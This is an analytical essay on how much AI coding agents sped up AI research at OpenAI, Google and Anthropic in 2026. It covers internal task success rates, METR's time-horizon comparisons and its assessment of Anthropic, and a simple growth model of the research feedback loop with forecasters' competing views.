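OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff had used coding agents since January. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. The agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, up from less than one before June.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours, a researcher stepped in at least once.

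OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November, also covered work that agents finished without help. The first two rows of the table give success rates from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other two rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's logistic curve to those rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a log scale.

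| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range METR has found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve became flatter and reached 80% only at very short tasks. The 80% estimate is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. If success on the longer tasks had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

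The type of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code. OpenAI still considers people central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced.

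In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research. Agents were automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

### The gap between benchmarks and internal work

Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 compare these internal records with the 80% horizons the models would have on METR's tasks, which Naam estimated from their ECI scores. The ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the estimates on METR's tasks for the same models are more than six hours. Naam's estimate for the frontier as a whole on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

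Naam responds to three objections from critics in an addendum. One is that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. METR's direct measurements, which don't use the index, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February. 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which suggests an 80% horizon of two to three hours. That is still 10 to 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the choice of index can explain only part of the gap.

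Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could affect the estimate of 26.7 hours, which describes the frontier, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. Anthropic's own figures are hard to compare with the others. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but that figure doesn't indicate how long the tasks were.

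The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR bases most of its task lengths on people's successful attempts, so someone has usually shown that the task can be done. But a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or make an unworkable idea work. Suppose that 15% of real tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For the model with a two-hour horizon in the earlier example, this cuts the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to about 5, but the 50% horizon only from 120 minutes to 79. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. A fair comparison would need the success rate of human researchers on the same tasks.

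METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular staff in a small test. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, the same task would be 5 to 18 times as long on METR's scale. That alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

These explanations account for a short horizon better than for a slowly growing one. A constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant ratio between newcomers' and insiders' times, would lower the line on a log chart without changing its slope. The slope could change if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and OpenAI reports that they did. Tasks with the same estimated length may therefore have been harder in October than in March. METR's collection avoids this problem because every model gets the same tasks, but it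 has fewer of the vague instructions and unfinished ideas found in real research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has published less about its agents' success on internal tasks, but it gave outsiders more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

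METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that data from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace, but newer unreleased models continue the faster trend.

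Like the ECI, AECI depends on assumptions about the scale. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace under other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper. The figure of 1.9 is therefore good evidence of some acceleration on benchmarks, but weak evidence that the pace doubled.

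METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. One researcher said that the team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and could now try many more. But a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the results, and may learn nothing useful from any of them.

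Code output is another rough measure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, found that under several standard economic models, the eightfold rise always implied a more than twofold increase in a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line is as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

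METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compiles public records of improvements in algorithms for seven problems, including chess software, file compression and the training of a small language model. AI had contributed to improvements on two of the problems, but progress had not clearly sped up on any of the seven by August. Companies don't publish their best training methods, so an acceleration inside Anthropic might not appear in these records.

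Outsiders can't check much of the case for acceleration at Anthropic. The company had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but they have to rely mainly on METR's judgement for AI's share of the acceleration.

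Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, the company said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version was less definite, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

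### A model of the feedback loop

AI research has an unusual product, because the product can do research. A simple model shows when this leads to accelerating growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by the compute it saves, so that A doubles when a result takes half as much compute as before. If E is research effort, then

growth rate of A = k·E^λ·A^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the easy improvements run out.

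When people do all the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does the research, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much effort. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

k·A^(λ−β).

This is Ord's equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ/β is above 1, exponential if it equals 1, and slower than exponential if it is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last one. The table uses β = 0.6 and a first doubling time of one year.

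| λ | λ/β | Months for each of the first five doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.67 | 12, 9.1, 6.9, 5.2, 4.0 | Hyperbolic |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 12, 15.8, 20.9, 27.6, 36.4 | Power of time |

With λ at 1.0, the software level would become infinite after about 50 months. In practice some limit would stop this first, since the compute a task needs can't fall below zero. With λ at 0.2, progress continues but keeps slowing, much as company growth does in Zhang and colleagues' equation. New chips and human recruits would add effort from outside the loop, so actual progress could slow less.

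Compute for experiments can move a company from the first row towards the last. Suppose that effort depends equally on labour and on experimental compute:

E = √(labour × compute).

If labour grows in proportion to A but compute stays fixed, E grows only as the square root of A, which halves the effect of λ. With λ at 1.0 and β at 0.6, the exponent on A falls from +0.4 to −0.1, so the same improvements in AI labour lead to gradually slowing growth instead of hyperbolic growth.

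### Which links the evidence supports

Tom Davidson of Forethought (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and uses METR's assessment to examine each. He is most impressed by the link from better models to more research labour. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the index in one year, and he would have expected so much extra labour to require a much larger gain. This supports the formula's assumption that effort rises strongly with A.

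The evidence is weaker on whether extra labour raises total research effort when compute doesn't keep up. Some economists think that progress depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer. In the 12 November version of the post, Davidson wrote that Anthropic's acceleration ruled out this view, because labour had sped up and compute growth had not. In a revision six days later, he claimed only that the evidence counts against it. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling can't test that. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs.

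The last link, from research effort to better models, depends on λ and β. Davidson thinks the evidence makes this link look slightly stronger, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Those who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that each unit of effort produced more progress than they had thought, unless hiring or growth in experimental compute sped up.

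Davidson expects progress to accelerate somewhat more than before but thinks it "could still go either way". METR's data support this caution. If AI began to supply much more labour, all three rows of the table would include a one-time rise to about twice the earlier pace. The rows differ in whether later doublings get faster, which about a year of noisy benchmark scores can't show.

### Cotra's extrapolation and its critics

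Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If each contributes half and only algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

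Progress in algorithms in turn depends on both labour and experimental compute. If effort is the square root of their product, as in the formula above, tripling effort with the same compute takes nine times the labour, so the range of two to three becomes four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. That estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported.

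A tenfold uplift of this kind would be like each researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. Unlike a tenfold larger team, it wouldn't require coordinating more people. Before METR's assessment, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold uplift in this sense very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

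If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. If labour's exponent were one third instead of one half, tripling research effort would take 27 times as much labour, over twice what the staff reported, and each further increase would be harder still. Cotra's estimate agrees with the staff's, which makes the exponent of one half more credible, but the staff's figure comes from emoji votes in a chat program.

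OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other delays. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Its September data show that the compute allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, while increased allocations to other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

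If AI models chose experiments so well that a laboratory needed only half as many, it would be like doubling the laboratory's compute for experiments. That would weaken the argument that compute limits AI progress. But choosing a good experiment for a given question is easier than deciding which questions a company should spend months on, and OpenAI's researchers still make those decisions themselves.

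Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, doubts that better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, because AI research also depends on compute for experiments. Davidson points out that automating AI research would still make progress much faster than today, even if it never accelerates on its own, so Erdil's doubts don't rule out a one-off speedup.

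### Slow transfer and faster research

It may seem impossible for agents to have an 80% horizon of a few minutes at work while also making research much faster. But an agent doesn't have to be reliable to save time. Consider tasks that take a researcher six hours, and suppose that it takes half an hour to give one to an agent and check the result. The agent completes 35% of them alone, as in OpenAI's October data. Suppose that it completes another 35% after an hour of help, and that the researcher spends the same hour on the remaining 30%, gives up and does the whole task by hand. The average time is then

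0.35 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 7.5 = 2.95 hours,

about half of the original six. The researcher works twice as fast with an agent that fails most of the time when left alone. The saving depends on cheap checking. If it took three hours to find out whether the agent's result was right, the average would rise to 5.45 hours and delegating would save little.

Research also rewards occasional successes more than many other jobs do. An agent that tests 20 ideas and finds one improvement is useful if a benchmark can identify the improvement, and the company can then use it in every copy of its next model. A bank can't accept 19 failed payments for each successful one. An 80% or 99% horizon may therefore be a good measure of an agent's value to a bank but a poor measure of its value to an AI laboratory.

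The two findings also rest on different measures. Naam compares benchmarks with unaided work, while METR's estimate of doubled progress comes mostly from benchmarks and other well-specified tasks. Agents could help Anthropic improve its benchmark scores twice as fast while the agents' performance on less clearly specified work improved more slowly. Both findings would then be right, but the feedback loop would be weaker than the index suggests, because better scores would add less research labour.
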